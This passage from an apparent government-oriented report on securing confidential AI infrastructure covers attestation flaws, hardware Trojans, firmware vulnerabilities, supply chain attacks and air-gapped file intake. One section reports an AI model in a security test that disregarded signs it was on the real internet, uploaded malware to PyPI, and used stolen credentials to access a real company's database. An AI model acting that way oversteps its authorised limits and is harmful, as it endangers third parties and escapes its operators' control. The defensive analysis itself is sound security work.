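| CUDA | Model weights, user data and GPU programs | Unknown, because NVIDIA's software is closed |

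These are mostly leaks of activity. The host might work out what kind of computation is running or roughly when, but Gu and colleagues did not recover any weights or prompts, and their findings don't let anyone forge a GPU report. Tampering is a lesser concern that they did not develop into a full attack. For example, a false signal on the scrubbing path might cause the driver to treat an earlier user's data as erased when it wasn't.

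The unknown entry matters most, because the weights and the analyst's text take the CUDA path. Gu and colleagues could only infer that CUDA encrypts this data. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed headers and signals and making transfer times less revealing. They did not test Blackwell, but Blackwell still used staging buffers in early 2026, so some of the findings may apply to it.

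### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

An attacker may be able to pass attestation by forwarding an honest server's report rather than forging one. The usual defence is to include a hash of the server's public key in the report. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this defence fails if the attacker obtains the matching private key.

Researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to examine seven ways to bind an attestation report to an encrypted connection during the handshake, the exchange that sets up the connection. All seven were insecure. The server produces its report partway through the handshake, before the two sides derive the keys that encrypt the data, and none of the seven methods ties the report to those keys.

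Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) describes the flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI in confidential virtual machines. The attacker extracts the temporary private key that an honest server used in the handshake, then presents that server's attestation report on a connection that ends elsewhere. The client accepts the connection as one to the honest server. The flaw affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both Intel and AMD machines. Sardar and colleagues list Meta's AI among the systems that use another of the seven methods.

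Sardar and colleagues describe this as an attack that needs no physical access. Sakurai argues that when the report includes the server's certificate, an attacker can get the private key only by a physical attack, but he assumes that the software inside the virtual machine has no bug that leaks the key. An agency should not rely on that assumption, given how much code serving software contains. Someone who found one memory-reading bug could steal the temporary key and impersonate the server.

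The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, while TEE.fail has no score. Sardar and colleagues cite this contrast as evidence that attested connections are among the weakest parts of confidential computing. But TEE.fail probably has no score because the chipmakers consider it out of scope, so the contrast is weak evidence.

Unlike the memory attacks, this problem has a software fix. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when the report can cover the keys that protect the data. Cocos AI issued a warning in March 2026, and Edgeless Systems, whose Contrast product used the same method, issued one on 29 July. The people drafting an internet standard with this flaw withdrew it on 23 July. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents a tool that binds a report to the state of the current connection without changes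 to the application. An agency buying a confidential AI service should ask when the service attests, because "attested TLS" can mean either design.

### Flaws in the processor's own code

AMD's defence against old, vulnerable firmware depends on a secret root seed inside each processor. In simplified form, the chip hashes the seed 255 − v times and gives the result to firmware version v, which uses it to make the key that signs reports. Version 10 receives the seed hashed 245 times, and version 11 receives it hashed 244 times. Hashing version 11's value once more produces version 10's, but the hash can't be reversed, so an attacker who breaks version 10 can't sign reports as version 11.

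This protection disappears if the attacker gets the root seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with the current type of TEE. They exploited a flaw in the permanent start-up code, which AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021, to run their own program on the chip's security processor. The program could not read the seed, but it could write to the part of the chip that stores it, which was enough to work the seed out. Shen and Qin could then forge a valid report for any firmware version.

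The attack requires control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware, but no probe. AMD's TEE is supposed to be safe from someone with those powers. Shen and Qin report that AMD considered no action necessary on the seed extraction, because the attacker must first exploit the older flaw. This is a poor reason, because the permanent code cannot be repaired and will still load old firmware, so an administrator can bring the older flaw back. An agency can reject all reports from Milan processors. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack on later generations.

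AMD has patched other flaws. EntrySign exploited weak cryptography in the check on microcode updates, which let an attacker load microcode that AMD had never signed. In 2026, Fabricked bypassed the TEE by misdirecting traffic inside the processor during start-up, and StackWarp used a fault in how processor cores share work to corrupt a confidential virtual machine. AMD's updates for such flaws have higher version numbers, so a verifier can reject servers that lack them if the agency raises its minimum version after each update.

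Intel's TEE has software flaws as well, including several new vulnerabilities that Google found in its security review of Intel TDX 1.5. In another attack, called BadAML, the host supplies hardware-description tables containing code, which the virtual machine's kernel runs with access to private memory. If the boot process doesn't measure those tables, the attestation report looks normal. According to the Ritual essay, TDX's standard firmware can measure them, but Google Cloud did not publish signed reference values for them.

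### Tying a report to a known machine

An attestation report identifies a processor and what it has loaded, but not where the processor is or who controls it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, June 2025) described this gap four months before TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only machines in trusted clouds, or only particular processors in buildings known to be secure.

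Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a simple way to check that a processor is on the server operator's list of approved machines. The operator reads each processor's unique identifier from its attestation evidence and signs a certificate for it. A verifier checks the attestation report in the usual way, then checks that the processor has one of these certificates. An attacker can still extract the key from a server at home, but the chipmaker's certificate ties that key to a processor that isn't on the operator's list, so the second check fails. The operator can also remove a machine from the list without waiting for the chipmaker.

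The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel servers. Sakurai also ran the software on evidence from AMD and Arm systems, using an emulator for Arm because no suitable hardware was available. These tests show that the method is fast. The argument that it is secure relies on reasoning about the certificates, and no one has reported trying to attack it.

Several alternatives exist:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main restriction |
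|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that runs servers | Does not check the hypervisor |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD processors, and in principle only cloud providers |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip or a virtual version of one | Slower and more complex |

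Intel now supplies software for its method, according to Sakurai. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) introduced Data Center Execution Assurance and tested a prototype with Intel TDX on Google Cloud. The method links the confidential virtual machine's measurements to those in the provider's security chip (TPM), and some versions also check the hypervisor. A TPM report takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, and Sakurai objects that the TPM brings its own vulnerabilities. This added complexity is a stronger objection than the delay, which is minor when a server attests once before loading a model.

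A government that runs its own data centre has the easiest case, because it can sign its own list without relying on a cloud provider. The list should also include the GPUs, since each has its own identity certificate. If it records which server each GPU is in, the verifier can reject a genuine GPU report that comes from another machine.

None of these methods measures a machine's location. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach) warns that a dishonest operator could remove a listed server from its building, and the server would still pass until its certificate expired or somebody updated the list. Short-lived certificates and regular physical inventories would reduce this risk.

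A stolen key is harder to deal with because the server never has to leave the rack. A technician could use a probe to extract the key from a listed Intel server and take it home, and an administrator could extract the root seed from a listed Milan server remotely. Either could then forge reports with an approved identifier until somebody discovered the theft. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines, so the agency still has to vet its staff and control who can open a server or rewrite its firmware.

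## Can the chips and firmware be vetted?

An approved list keeps unknown servers from getting the agency's keys, but a chip altered before delivery would still be on the list. Its certificate would be genuine and its report would look normal, because attestation measures the code a chip loads, not the circuits that do the measuring. The agency has to vet the chips and their preinstalled firmware by other means.

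### What a malicious chip could do

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits. Someone could insert one during design, fabrication or packaging, according to *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022). A designer, or a company that licenses circuit blocks, could add a secret command that reads out a protected key. A worker at the foundry, the factory that makes the chip, could swap a few logic gates in the layout file. The packaging factory mounts the GPU beside its memory chips, and someone there might add a small chip on the wires between them. A tap there could expose the model's weights, because an H100 keeps them unencrypted in its memory.

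Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, designed a Trojan as small as one gate and tested it in a real chip. They added it to the layout of the OR1200, an open-source processor. Each time a certain wire switches, a small capacitor empties into a larger one and raises its voltage by

ΔV = C_unit × (V_DD − V₀) / (C_unit + C_main)

where V_DD is the supply voltage, V₀ is the larger capacitor's voltage before the switch, and C_unit and C_main are the sizes of the two capacitors. If the larger one is nine times the size of the smaller, each switch closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and the voltage passes half of V_DD on the seventh switch. When it reaches a set threshold, the circuit flips the bit that gives a program administrator rights. The charge also leaks away constantly, so ordinary software, which seldom switches that wire, doesn't set off the Trojan. A program written for the purpose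 can do so without any special rights.

An attacker could also split a backdoor between the chip and the model. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) adjusted up to three neurons in an image classifier so that their values rose unusually high when a picture contained a trigger, such as a small red square. On unaltered hardware, the model still labelled these pictures correctly, so an agency testing it there would find nothing wrong. On an altered accelerator, one added circuit monitors a few bits of those neurons' values and another changes the final answer when those values jump. The attack worked on every triggered picture in three standard tests, and the added circuits used as little as 0.01% of the chip's area and power.

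Amgain and colleagues studied custom chips for small devices and excluded GPUs. A GPU would probably be harder to attack this way, because software determines which circuit computes each neuron. The attack may also need two accomplices, one with access to the model and one with access to the chip. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for analysing attackers who work together at different stages.

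*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) proposes a simple form of sabotage in which a change made before fabrication causes the accelerator's arithmetic circuits to wear out early. The chip would pass its factory tests, then start making errors in service that an operator could easily mistake for ordinary ageing.

These are laboratory results and designs, mostly for chips far simpler than a GPU. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that incidents involving AI accelerators have not been widely observed. They cite a documented backdoor in a military-grade programmable chip, but the chip's manufacturer described that feature as an internal test facility.

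### Why inspection misses things

Inspectors can grind down a chip and compare electron-microscope pictures of its layers with the layout file. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 test of this on four chips, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. The researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so they edited the layout files to create 40 mismatches. Their software found 37 and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the ready-made logic blocks engineers use to build a chip.

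In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reused the same images to test whether a better microscope would solve the problem. They averaged many pictures of each cell to remove blur and dirt, then compared cells of equal width that do different jobs. This method found every change in the original test, but five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library had identical patterns of visible contacts. Most of the look-alikes they found were a gate and its inverse, such as one that passes a signal on and one that flips it.

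They then used such pairs to design a backdoor in Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre layout, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. Nobody manufactured these chips, although the pictures of the cells came from real ones. The backdoor is also crude, since testing whether the processor refuses a forbidden request would reveal it. Imaging that shows the chemical treatment of the silicon might tell some of the look-alike cells apart, but at much greater cost. A chip designer could more cheaply avoid using those cells, but a GPU's buyer has no say in which cells the designer uses.

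An AI GPU would be far harder to inspect. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors. At the Bochum false-alarm rate, a chip with a billion standard cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms to check. The agency also doesn't have the layout file it would need to compare with the pictures, and NVIDIA has strong commercial reasons not to share it.

Testing only a sample of chips can also miss tampering, because a foundry might alter just part of a batch, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* warns. If it altered five chips in 100 and an inspector destroyed ten at random to inspect them, the inspector would miss all five about 58% of the time. X-ray methods could in principle image every chip without damaging it, but *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes this research as at an early stage. Dorschel and colleagues add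 that current versions either need a particle accelerator or cannot show enough detail.

### The disputed Supermicro implants

In the best-known allegation of hardware tampering, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on motherboards sold by the American company Supermicro while the boards were being made in China. According to Fortune (2018), the story relied on unnamed US officials, and the chips were supposedly disguised as signal conditioning couplers, another type of component. Security testers had supposedly found them while examining servers from Elemental, a video-compression company that Amazon was about to buy. The chips allegedly let spies control a server remotely and alter its operating system.

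The companies denied it in unusually plain terms. Apple (2018), which the story named as a victim, said it had never found malicious chips in any server or contacted the FBI about such an incident. Its best guess was that the reporters had confused the matter with an infected driver on one Supermicro server in an Apple laboratory. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the denials, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. An investigations firm hired by Supermicro (2018) tested a sample of boards, including the model in the article, and found no malicious hardware. That test is weaker evidence than the denials, because a sample could easily miss implants on a few targeted boards.

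Bloomberg published a longer account in February 2021. According to Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, it cited 14 former officials on years of federal scrutiny, including an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012. Supermicro's (2021) rebuttal quoted the NSA as saying it "cannot confirm that this incident" ever occurred. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, notes that Bloomberg never retracted the first story, but that the second relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources and that no spy chip had appeared in public.

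The strongest reason for doubt is that nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, argued that if spies had put implants on boards in large numbers, somebody would already have published a photograph, and that there are easier ways to plant a backdoor. The specific claims are probably wrong, though a secret investigation could have found something the public has not seen. The technique is feasible, however, since *Modchips of the State*, a December 2018 conference talk, presented a working proof of concept for an implant attached to a server's management controller.

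### From trusted foundries to evidence

The US government has mostly tried to control who makes its chips instead of inspecting them afterwards. The DoD and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry Program in 2004, and IBM became its sole foundry under a ten-year contract (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). The Department of War describes the programme as guaranteeing access to advanced chipmaking in the small quantities government typically needs.

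IBM then sold its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, whose main investor was an arm of the United Arab Emirates government, and the DoD moved the programme's contract to GlobalFoundries' American subsidiary. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing chips with features below 12 nanometres, so the programme could no longer guarantee access to the most advanced chips. The DoD awarded Intel $3 billion in 2024 for a "Secure Enclave" programme to fill this gap.

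The trusted foundry programme keeps classified designs away from unauthorised people but by itself provides no additional assurance, according to 27 experts whom the Air Force's chief scientist assembled at Congress's request (Coleman, 2023, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*). Buyers have to assume that staff with security clearances did not sabotage the chip.

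The alternative is to look for signs of tampering in the data a modern factory already collects. An unexplained delay in one lot might mean that somebody had a chance to interfere with it, and a change in processing might mean that somebody treated the lot differently. The DoD called this "quantifiable assurance", a name the panel rejected because nobody can measure assurance as a number. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that designated laboratories and a funding programme already existed for it. However, the DoD said it could not plan the change until somebody had proved the new method at least as protective as the old one. Congress worried that this standard was impossible to meet, since nobody can fully prove either method.

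Coleman's panel recommended using both. Policy has since moved that way. Blessing reports that a 2025 instruction, DODI 5200.50, requires evidence-based assurance in decisions about chips, mainly to widen the options when no trusted supplier is available. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that IBM has a ten-year, $576 million contract to set up an "evidence based trusted enclave" within a commercial plant.

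Neither approach helps much when an agency is buying GPUs. The DoD's data-based method covered custom and programmable chips but not off-the-shelf ones, which make up most of what the department buys. It also depends on the foundry agreeing to share its data. In 2023 there was no plan to accredit any process more advanced than 12 nanometres, and leading GPUs are made with much more advanced processes.

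### Where AI chips come from, and what the bans reach

TSMC makes NVIDIA's leading GPUs and most of the chips that compete with them, mainly in Taiwan. In October 2025 NVIDIA and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell GPUs from TSMC's plant in Arizona, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for the advanced packaging that joins a GPU to its memory. Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona and plans to start production in 2028. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from the American company Micron.

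Moving fabrication to Arizona makes supply more secure, but it may do little against Trojans. Coleman's panel considered making masks and wafers the least vulnerable stage of an advanced chip's life, because an adversary would struggle to change anything there without detection. It put the highest risk in design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration. Most of the laboratory attacks assume tampering at or near the foundry, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the panel, because the attacker whom Dorschel and colleagues describe needs only to edit a design file on its way to the factory. The production line would then make the altered design as specified, and its process data could look normal.

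US bans instead target named suppliers. Section 889 of the defence law for fiscal 2019 bars federal agencies from buying telecommunications and video-surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. It also restricts contracts with companies that use such equipment. From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the law for fiscal 2023 bars agencies from buying electronics for national security systems, among others, that contain chips from three Chinese companies: SMIC, a foundry; YMTC, which makes flash storage; and CXMT, which makes memory.

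Neither ban covers a GPU made by TSMC. Section 5949 matters more for the cheaper parts around it, such as a drive with YMTC storage or a power controller that SMIC made for another company. Those parts may be several suppliers away from the company that sells the server, and the law lets sellers rely on their suppliers' certificates without commissioning an audit. The law also doesn't require agencies to remove equipment they already have. The bans can reduce a hostile government's influence over the supply chain, but they don't help detect a tampered part from a permitted company.

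### Forty pieces of firmware

Attackers can change firmware after manufacture, which makes it a more practical target than silicon. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a typical eight-GPU server, has 40 components with updatable firmware: the GPUs, four NVLink switches, ten network adapters, ten drives, six power supplies, the motherboard (its start-up firmware) and the management controller. This count excludes smaller parts, such as programmable logic chips. Identical parts share a firmware file, so an agency would have perhaps ten different files to track.

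Each device should install only firmware updates that its maker has signed. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that the device needs no secret to check the signature, only a public key that nobody can overwrite. A thief who extracted a server's attestation key therefore could not use it to sign firmware for that server.

Rollback protection stops an attacker from reinstalling an old, flawed firmware version that the maker once signed. The maker gives each release a security number, and the device stores the lowest number it will accept, often by burning tiny fuses that nobody can restore. If version 7 has a serious flaw, the update to version 8 raises the minimum to 8, and the device then rejects version 7 despite its valid signature. However, the owner can't go back if version 8 proves unreliable. AMD's Milan processors lack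 this protection. Their permanent code still loads old firmware, so an attacker could reinstall a flawed version.

### A flaw in a management controller

The management controller deserves special attention because it can also reinstall a server's software and operate its keyboard and screen remotely. The security company Rapid7 (2013) describes access to one as "effectively physical access to the host system".

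Many server makers build their controllers' firmware on MegaRAC, a product of the American company AMI. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085, with the maximum severity score of 10. The controller accepts commands through a web interface that normally requires a login, but the firmware could skip the login for requests from the server's own operating system, which arrive over a private internal link. It identified these requests by a header line that recorded the address at which each request had arrived. An outsider could forge that line to give the internal address, bypass the login and create an administrator account.

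From there an attacker could install malicious firmware, switch the server off repeatedly or damage it permanently. The affected products included HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight NVIDIA GPUs. AMI supplied a fix that March, but each server maker had to build it into its own firmware, and each owner had to install the update. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. It was the first management controller flaw on the list.

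A signature check would not have helped, because the flaw was in genuine AMI code. A GPU's attestation report would not have helped either, because it doesn't cover the controller. A separate, closely guarded network for management traffic would have kept out most attackers, but not a malicious insider with access to it.

The problem extends beyond AMI. A 2026 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON explored how an attacker with no login could get from the network to running code on the server itself. Its slides list results for controllers from HPE, Supermicro and Dell, and for NVIDIA's BlueField network processor, although some attacks got further than others.

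### Checking a machine on delivery

When a server arrives, the agency can check whether it is the one that left the factory. NIST, the US standards institute, demonstrated a method with several computer makers in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34, 2022). At the factory, the maker lists the machine's main components and their serial numbers, then signs the list as a "platform certificate" tied to a key in the machine's security chip. The agency's software later confirms that the chip holds that key and checks the installed components' serial numbers against the list.

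Checking a server's parts against the maker's list of serial numbers would expose a replaced drive, an added network card or a different motherboard. Dell and HPE offer such lists with their servers, and the NSA publishes free software for checking them. The check would miss an implant with no serial number, a Trojan inside a listed chip, or anything fitted before the maker drew up the list. It would also miss an attacker who opened the server, extracted its attestation key with a probe and closed it again. A counterfeit part could copy a serial number, so a GPU's own certificate is better evidence that the GPU is genuine. Some makers add a lock that stops the machine from starting until the customer enters a secret, as Ruiloba Portilla describes.

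The records also have to be updated after delivery. If a technician replaces a failed drive and nobody updates the list, a server that hasn't been tampered with fails the check. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong result could lead to AI hardware worth millions being rejected.

A hardware bill of materials lists the parts on each circuit board and the companies that made them. It would help an agency find a banned supplier's chip, or every server with a part newly found to be faulty. CISA published a voluntary format for these lists in 2023. The fiscal 2026 defence law requires a DoD policy on AI security risks, including counterfeit parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A supplier can write an accurate list only if it knows its own suppliers well. Software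 can instead build a list from a running machine, but it detects only parts that respond to it, and many small chips do not.

### Independent review and open designs

Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a product that compares a server's firmware, including the GPUs', with a database of more than 15 million known good images. The company says US agencies and defence networks use it. Such a comparison would catch outdated firmware or malicious firmware that an attacker had installed. It would have passed the flawed MegaRAC code as genuine until somebody discovered the flaw. The document is sales material and contains no test results, so an agency should try the product on firmware it has altered itself.

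To find unknown flaws, people have to read the code or take the compiled firmware apart. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, has run a scheme called S.A.F.E. for this since 2023, with support from Google and Microsoft. A device maker gives its source code to an approved security company, which publishes a signed summary with the hash of the firmware it reviewed. An agency can then check that its device runs that version. The review helps most with mistakes like AMI's. Reviewers can still overlook a well-hidden backdoor, and each update needs a new review.

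Caliptra applies the same idea to the root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began the project in 2022 to produce an open design for a small block inside a larger chip. The block holds the chip's identity, checks its first firmware and signs its measurements. Anyone can study its circuit design and permanent start-up code, whereas the equivalents in an H100 are closed. AMD announced plans to use Caliptra in products from 2026, and the second version supports ML-DSA-87, the signature method on the NSA's list. Public review should catch weak cryptography or a badly written start-up check before either becomes permanent in millions of chips.

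The block still has to go into a chip whose other circuits are secret, and a flaw in those circuits could let an attacker bypass it. A buyer also can't confirm that the foundry manufactured the published design. Ibex, the processor that Dorschel and colleagues altered by swapping two cells, is open-source. It is also the main processor in OpenTitan, another open root of trust.

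## How are software and models checked on a classified network?

An agency that has vetted its servers still has to load outside software and models onto them and keep both up to date. On an air-gapped network, staff download the files on a connected computer and carry them across, and can bring in a malicious file this way. Recent attacks on AI software show what checks on these files have to catch.

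### Malicious releases of genuine software

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets an application reach many models through one interface, which makes it useful to an agency with several AI suppliers. Attackers published malware under its name twice in 2026.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that on 24 March a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software, and that both versions stole passwords and keys. LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes new versions, ran a vulnerability scanner called Trivy. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the pipeline always installed the newest Trivy without checking its hash, so it installed a malicious version that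 the attackers had published. This exposed the token that LiteLLM used to upload to PyPI, which let the group in. Callum McMahon, a researcher at another company, raised the alarm after the malware disrupted his computer.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked the files. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, which is about 260,000 installs in that much time. From these figures, PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs took the newest version. A signature check could have stopped this attack, because the attackers had an upload token but had not gone through the project's normal release process. However, LiteLLM did not adopt PyPI's system for proving where a release came from until after the attack, so its users had nothing to check.

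LiteLLM then rebuilt its pipeline. According to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, the changes include signed container images, isolated test environments and publishing without long-lived credentials.

On 21 October the new pipeline published malware too. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this to a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally put in a public code repository in May. Staff soon removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter an internal tool for running AI agents and found a login token with full control of LiteLLM's code on GitHub. The attacker collected two more engineers' tokens and pointed the pipeline at a malicious copy of the source code. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to one device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the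 same week to get fixes out faster. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. LiteLLM noticed within about 80 minutes.

A signature check would have accepted this version, since LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" it. Checking the build record might have caught it. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the container image's build record listed its source as Berri-AI/litellm, while the real project is BerriAI/litellm. A person could easily miss the hyphen, but a program comparing the recorded source with the expected one would have refused the image. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that the official source code for version 1.107.0 did not contain the malware, so comparing the package with that source would also have exposed it. The attacker could have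 defeated both checks by putting the malware in the official repository, although anyone reading the code there might then have spotted it.

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads and that the attacker was trying stolen cloud logins within hours. This theft would have failed on an air-gapped network because the malware could not have sent anything out. Malware that deleted files or altered a model's answers would still work there.

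Ultralytics, which makes object-recognition software, was attacked in two different ways in quick succession in December 2024. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker first tampered with a cache of files that the project's pipeline used during builds. The genuine pipeline then published the infected versions with valid signed records, so a signature check would have accepted them. The attacker later uploaded more versions directly, using an old token that nobody had revoked. Those had no signed record, so a check that required one would have rejected them. A user had raised the alarm after noticing that the published package differed from the source code on GitHub.

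A signature check can therefore stop an attacker who steals a way to upload files, but not one who controls the release pipeline.

### A package that Claude uploaded

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of how its Claude Mythos 5 model had uploaded malware to PyPI during a security test. The model's task was to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the system connected. According to Sophos, Claude found a document telling developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, and created a malicious package with that name.

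Claude needed an email address to open a PyPI account. It tried and failed to pay for a phone number to register one, then found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It published three versions of the package, and 15 systems installed it. Claude used credentials from one of those systems to get into a real security company's database. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless because Claude had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

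A signature check would not have helped here, because the name had no genuine publisher whose signature the check could require. An agency faces this risk if its software depends on packages that exist only on its internal network. If the agency's connected computer also looks for those names on PyPI, anyone who registers them there can supply the files. The torchtriton attack of 2022 worked in much the same way. The agency can prevent this by specifying the source of every package as well as its name.

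### Preparing the files

Suppose the agency wants to bring in its 140-gigabyte model, with vLLM to serve it and LiteLLM in front. Both programs depend on many other packages, so the intake team starts with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including the ones other packages need. PyPI warns that listing version numbers without hashes is not enough.

A team that had locked LiteLLM at version 1.106.2 would have kept getting that version throughout the October attack. But a team that made its lock file during the attack could have recorded the malware's hash, and every later check against that hash would have accepted the malware.

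PyPI therefore also recommends a "cooldown", a period such as three days during which users refuse any newly published version. PyPI blocked the March files in about two and a half hours and the October files in under two hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided both. A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. A backdoor that did nothing until its trigger appeared could go unnoticed through a cooldown of any practical length.

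The team should also remove packages it doesn't need. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the official library of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models without using that library, so the attack did not affect it.

Next, the team scans everything for known malware and known flaws. It should do this on an isolated computer with no valuable credentials, because attackers got into LiteLLM through a scanner in March. It should also scan each package before installing it. The October malware ran whenever Python started, even if nobody opened LiteLLM, so running a Python-based scanner after installing the package would have triggered it. Scanners are much better at recognising old malware than new malware.

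The format of model files also needs to be checked. Many older models use pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include importing a function by name and calling it. Loading the file can therefore run any command its author chose. Scanners look for the names of dangerous functions, but no list can cover all the ways to cause harm with apparently innocent ones.

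Safetensors, the format of the contractor's model earlier, is the safer choice. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each block of weights with its name, shape and position. The rest is numbers, so the file has no instructions to run. If a model comes only as a pickle file, the team can convert it on an isolated machine, then sign the converted copy with its own key because the developer's signature no longer matches. Safetensors doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, and the team still has to check the templates and any code in the same folder.

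The team then packs the serving software into a container image, a single package with the program and the libraries it needs. A hardened image leaves out tools an intruder could use, such as a compiler, and runs the program without administrator rights. The DoD keeps a collection of hardened images called Iron Bank, which saves each office from building its own. The team should select an image by its hash, because its label can be reassigned to a different image. In October, LiteLLM's `main-stable` label pointed to the malicious image for about two and a half hours.

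### Crossing the gap

Staff can carry the files across on an approved disk or send them through a data diode, a link that physically works in only one direction. In a typical design, one side has a light transmitter and the other has only a receiver. No request for lost data can travel back, so the sender adds extra data for repairing errors or sends everything twice. At one gigabit per second, the 140-gigabyte model takes about 19 minutes to send once. Checking and approving it will usually take far longer.

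Some transfer systems also inspect the files they transfer. This works fairly well for text documents, where a filter can remove hidden code, but a filter cannot determine whether a model's billions of weights are harmless.

Staff inside the network then hash everything again and compare the results with a list that the intake team signed. The public key for that list should already have arrived by a separate route. The staff also check the developer's signature on the model, using the root certificate that the supplier handed over in person. These checks would catch a disk that someone swapped or altered on the way, but not malware that the intake team had approved by mistake, so the inside team should also run a different scanner, ideally with more recent data.

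Approved files go to an internal mirror, a private copy of the package index and model store. Servers should be able to install only from the mirror. The agency adds its own signature to each approved file, and the servers check the signature again when they load the file, which protects against an administrator who alters the mirror. The mirror should keep older versions so that engineers can revert if an update fails.

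### Checks that normally need the internet

Several of the checks described so far normally get fresh information from a vendor or a public service. A local verifier, which the agency runs inside the network, has to use copies of that information.

| Question | Usual online source | Copy the agency can bring in | Risk when the copy is old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the issuer revoked this certificate? | The issuer's revocation service | A signed list of revoked certificates | The verifier accepts a stolen key |
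| Is this firmware version approved? | The chipmaker's reference values | The same values in a signed file | The verifier rejects new firmware or accepts a withdrawn version |
| Did the developer's signature enter a public log? | The transparency log | The log's signed proof, stored with the file | Nobody inside sees false signatures made since |
| Does this software have known flaws? | A vulnerability database | A copy of the database | The scanner passes software with a newly discovered flaw |

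The vendor's signature protects these files equally well on a disk and on a website, so the main problem is their age. If the agency collects new data every 14 days and needs five days to check and transfer it, the copy in use will be 19 days old just before its replacement arrives. If NVIDIA revoked a GPU key the day after a collection, the classified network would still accept that key for another 18 days.

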